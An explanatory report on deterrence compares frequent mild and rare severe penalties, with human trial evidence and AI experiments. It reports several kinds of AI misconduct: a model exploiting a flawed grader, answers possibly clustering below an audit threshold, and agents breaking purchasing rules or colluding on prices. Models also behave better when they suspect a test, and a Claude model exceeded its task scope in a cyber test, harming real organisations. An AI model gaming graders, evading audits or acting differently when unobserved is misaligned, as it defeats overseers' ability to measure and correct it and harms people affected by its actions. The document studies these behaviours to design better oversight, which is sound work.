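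Lattimore and colleagues (2016) repeated the trial with about 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, and found no significant reduction in arrests. The four sites largely ran the programme as intended, so poor delivery doesn't seem to explain the failure. Ordinary probation there may have been stricter than in Hawaii, leaving less room for improvement. The larger trial deserves more weight, so the human evidence for frequent mild penalties is weaker than it looked after the Hawaiian trial.

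### A language model trained under audits

A developer can control penalties in training much more exactly than a court can. Wang and colleagues used this control to compare frequent mild fines with rare severe ones. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), to write answers that scored well with an automatic grader. The grader had flaws, so the model could raise its score without writing better answers. The researchers audited a random share of the answers with a more accurate but more expensive grader.

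Let S be the cheap grader's score for an answer and G the accurate grader's score. An answer that escaped an audit earned S. An audited answer earned

G − F × max(0, S − G − τ)

S − G is the part of the score that the answer didn't deserve. The tolerance τ allows for ordinary disagreement between graders, and the researchers set it so that S − G exceeded it for about 10% of answers before training. F is the fine for each point of S − G above τ.

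Suppose the less accurate grader gives an answer 2, the more accurate one gives it 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.5. The undeserved score is 1.5, which is 1 point above the tolerance. The answer earns 2 if it isn't audited, but an audit reduces that to −4.5 if F is 5 and to −49.5 if F is 50.

Wang and colleagues paired audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20% with fines of 50, 20 and 5, so the audit rate times the fine (p × F) was always 1. Each training run had 600 steps of 512 answers. Afterwards, two judge models from another family compared the trained and original models' answers to 300 prompts. The win rate is how often the judges chose the trained model's answer.

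| Condition | Audit rate | Fine (F) | Win rate | Share of score gain that was undeserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | None | 66.6% | 41% |
| Rare, severe fines | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Medium | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Frequent, mild fines | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Accurate grader scores everything | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | None |

On average, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 6.5 points). The researchers had specified this test before running it. Rare severe fines did barely better than no audits. They halved the undeserved share of the score gain, so the model exploited the cheap grader less, but its answers were not much better.

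The comparison is slightly uneven because an audit takes back the undeserved score as well as imposing a fine. In the example above, a 20% chance of losing 6.5 points is an average loss of 1.3 points, while a 2% chance of losing 51.5 points is an average loss of 1.03. Frequent audits therefore imposed a somewhat larger average penalty and also gave the model more accurate scores to learn from. But these differences can't explain most of the result. Nearly all the improvement came between the 2% and 5% audit rates, where the average penalty in the example rises only from 1.03 to about 1.08. Audits at 5% raised the win rate by only 1.4 points without fines, compared with 4.3 points with fines.

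It is less clear that 20% is better than 5%. The difference between them was half a point, and the three runs at 5% varied by more than that.

### Why rare fines taught the model so little

Training maximises the average reward, so in principle it is risk neutral and should treat the three combinations of audit rate and fine almost alike. The difference came at least partly from noise. For an answer 1 point over the tolerance, the average fine is 1 under every combination, but the standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) is 7 when fines are rare and 2 when they are frequent. Estimating the average fine equally well would therefore take about 12 times as many answers when fines are rare.

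This noise is particularly harmful because of the training method, which has the model write eight answers to each prompt and rates each one against the average of the other seven. Suppose all eight exploit the cheap grader in the same way. At a 2% audit rate, there is an 85% chance that none is audited, and the model then learns nothing about the fine. If one is audited, it rates about 50 points below the rest. The other seven rate about 7 points above average, so training reinforces them even though they did the same thing. At a 20% audit rate, there is an 83% chance of at least one audit, and a single fine of 5 distorts the other ratings by less than a point.

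In Wang and colleagues' runs, the lowest rating any answer received was −28.7 with rare fines, −7.5 with frequent fines and −1.3 without audits. A few fined answers therefore dominated whole training steps.

This explanation has little to do with why certainty might deter people more than severity. Criminals may discount distant punishments or enjoy risk, but a training algorithm does neither. The agreement between Nagin's review and the training result is therefore weaker support for a general law than it seems. The explanation also suggests that a developer could make rare fines work better by training on more answers per step or by limiting how far one fine can move a rating, though the researchers tested neither change.

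The models in the study had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the audits used just one of them, with one inexpensive grader. A more capable model might infer the audit rule from a description or from hints in its environment, much as agents in the Hugging Face incident came to expect a scorer that didn't exist. It could then respond to fines it had never encountered, and it might also find better ways to avoid them. The audit rate was also fixed, whereas in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues the auditor learned alongside the solver.

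### Scores just below an audit threshold

Wang and colleagues also tested targeted audits. A second grader, from a different model family, scored each answer. They audited an answer whenever the first grader's score exceeded the second's by more than a fixed threshold, which they set to audit 5% of the original model's answers. As training changed the answers, the graders disagreed more often, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%.

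Targeted audits produced a win rate of 73.1%, the highest of any scheme that audited only some answers, but they used more audits than the random scheme at 5%. Random audits at 5% raised the win rate by 0.28 points per thousand audits, compared with 0.26 for targeted audits. At a 20% random rate, the gain was less than 0.08 points per thousand, so the additional audits helped much less. A developer who needs a predictable number of audits has a good reason to choose random ones, but might still prefer targeted audits if the quality of the answers matters most.

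A known threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. In Spain, a special tax unit monitors firms with revenue above €6 million, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found unusually many firms reporting slightly less than that. Economists call this bunching and measure it by drawing a smooth curve through the data on either side of the range where they suspect bunching, then counting how many more cases fall in that range than the curve predicts.

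When Wang and colleagues applied this method to the gap between the two graders' scores, they found 3.7% more answers than expected just below the threshold. Under random audits, which had no threshold to avoid, the same region held only 0.1% more answers than expected. The difference between the two schemes had a 95% confidence interval of −0.2% to 7.6%, so it could be due to chance.

The share of answers that triggered an audit rose during training, so any avoidance of targeted audits was also small. The result mainly justifies looking for bunching in bigger models and longer runs.

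### Agents that are told about a penalty

The model in these training runs encountered fines as changes in its reward. A platform that announces its penalties instead relies on agents to read about them and reason. The purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, which varied both the fine and the wording of the rule, shows how unreliable this can be. Violations were profitable on average under the mild threat of an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, but lost money under the strong threat of a "likely" audit and a $7,200 fine.

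The next table compares the mild threat, with the rule stated as a command, and the strong threat, with the rule stated as optional.

| Model | Command, mild threat | Optional rule, strong threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the deterrence condition | Violate | Comply |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% complied | 100% complied |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 84% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48% | 48% |
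| GLM 4.7 Flash | 62% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 18% |

Of the 12 models in the experiment, seven complied less often when breaking the rule would lose money on average than when it would save money, and only Mistral complied more often. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little. Still, the wording of the rule clearly affected compliance more than the expected penalty did for several models.

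Some models respond to the size of the threat when the wording of the rule stays the same. With the rule stated as a command, Gemini's compliance rose from 34% back to 100% when the strong threat replaced the mild one. But the fine and the chance of an audit rose together, and the instructions described that chance in words, without a number. The experiment can't show whether the chance of an audit matters more than the size of the fine, or whether an agent would treat a 5% audit rate differently from a 10% one.

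With a neutrally worded rule and the mild threat, telling agents that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. One fine elsewhere is weak evidence about the odds of an audit, so these models resemble the firms in Uruguay more than agents that carefully calculate their risk. News that another company had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, but it reduced compliance by 41 points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 points for Grok. A platform might therefore gain more from publicising its penalties than from publishing its audit rate.

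Pressure from users could outweigh the threat. With the same neutral wording and mild threat, an urgent deadline from the user cut compliance to 9% or less in all 12 models.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues told the agents in their simulated town how likely a reported crime was to end in a sanction. In one version, a report "may be proven" by witnesses. In the other, a signed record of every action meant that a reported crime was always proven. Across five pairs of runs, agents committed 154 crimes in the first version and 118 in the second. One agent, instructed to create conflict, committed most of the crimes in both versions, but crimes by the other nine agents fell from 28 to 11.

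The researchers roughly estimate that crime was profitable on average in both versions, because agents reported only about a third of crimes. The other nine agents may therefore have responded more to the promise of certain proof than to the real odds. An earlier set of runs supports this. Agents could report crimes only at a police station, and under certain proof they reported 11 crimes in five runs. Even so, the nine agents committed 9 crimes, compared with 39 in runs without enforcement. The numbers are small, the runs varied a lot, and the researchers changed both the proof and what they told agents about it.

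*Law in Silico* (2025) used the model Qwen2.5-72B to simulate decisions about theft, assault and prostitution in several countries. Here too, simulated crime fell as the described legal consequences became more severe. But a model playing a citizen may be reproducing what it has read about people, which is poor evidence of how it would act as a purchasing agent.

Actually deducting fines from an agent's earnings does not necessarily work better than describing them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) added a "warden", played by the same language model, that could fine agents for keeping prices high. The fines had only a minor effect on collusion, and with some instructions they brought no improvement. The fines were generally a few percent of total profit, so this result is compatible with the deterrence condition if the agents earned more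 than that from colluding.

The design of a fine can also matter as much as its average size. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) bases one of its regulators on a 2005 model of human cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same however much the cartel overcharges. Damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price, and so does a higher chance of detection.

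Agents may also miss an incentive that they would follow if shown the expected payoffs, as *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* found. Its models had to report which factors influenced an answer. One rule made the chance of an audit proportional to what the model reported, which rewarded leaving factors out, while the other made the chance independent of the report, which rewarded telling the truth.

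The same paper calculated that, across 600 artificial cases, a perfect maximiser would suppress factors in about 40% under the proportional rule with the most common scoring methods. If every report also had at least a 10% chance of an audit, regardless of its content, the maximiser would tell the truth in 98.4% of cases. This supports combining targeted audits with a minimum random rate. If violations do lose money, a platform that wants current models to benefit from such a rule should state the likely gain and loss from a violation. For models like Gemini, which treated a weak fine as permission, it would be safer to state the rule as a command and omit the fine.

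### Models that suspect a test

A further problem with any experiment on language models is that the model may realise it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

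A model may notice a test without changing what it does. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for cases where noticing a test did change its behavior. In 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

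A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results on a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added one line to the instructions telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Peralice ran the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the large drop comes from a single task.

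If agents on the marketplace behaved like this and could recognise audits in advance, they would cheat in 7% of audited transactions and 34% of the others. With a 5% audit rate, the marketplace would estimate a violation rate of 7%, when the true rate was about 33%. Even the 34% figure could understate how often the model misbehaves when it does not suspect a test, because it may have suspected one before anyone mentioned it.

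A dispute over another incident shows how hard it is to interpret good behaviour. In a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that when researchers later replayed the situation, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and newer Claude models in between 0% and 13%. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree over whether better training or greater awareness of testing explains the newer models' lower rates, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

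Both explanations predict that a model will hold back in a test, so more tests of the same kind won't distinguish between them. A model that has learned not to attack will still hold back when it is confident that nobody is watching, but one that holds back because it judges a test likely may attack once it is confident that the situation is real. Researchers have to vary how likely the model judges a test to be, as peralice did, and see whether its behaviour changes.

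Suspicion is useful for deterrence, however. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected observation in 96% of real transactions, and behaved well because of it, the marketplace would get the compliance it wants at a very low audit rate. This would stop working if models learned that most of their actions go unobserved, which they could do by encountering enough unaudited work in training or reading accurate accounts of how rarely platforms check. The marketplace would then need an audit rate high enough to deter violations without that suspicion.
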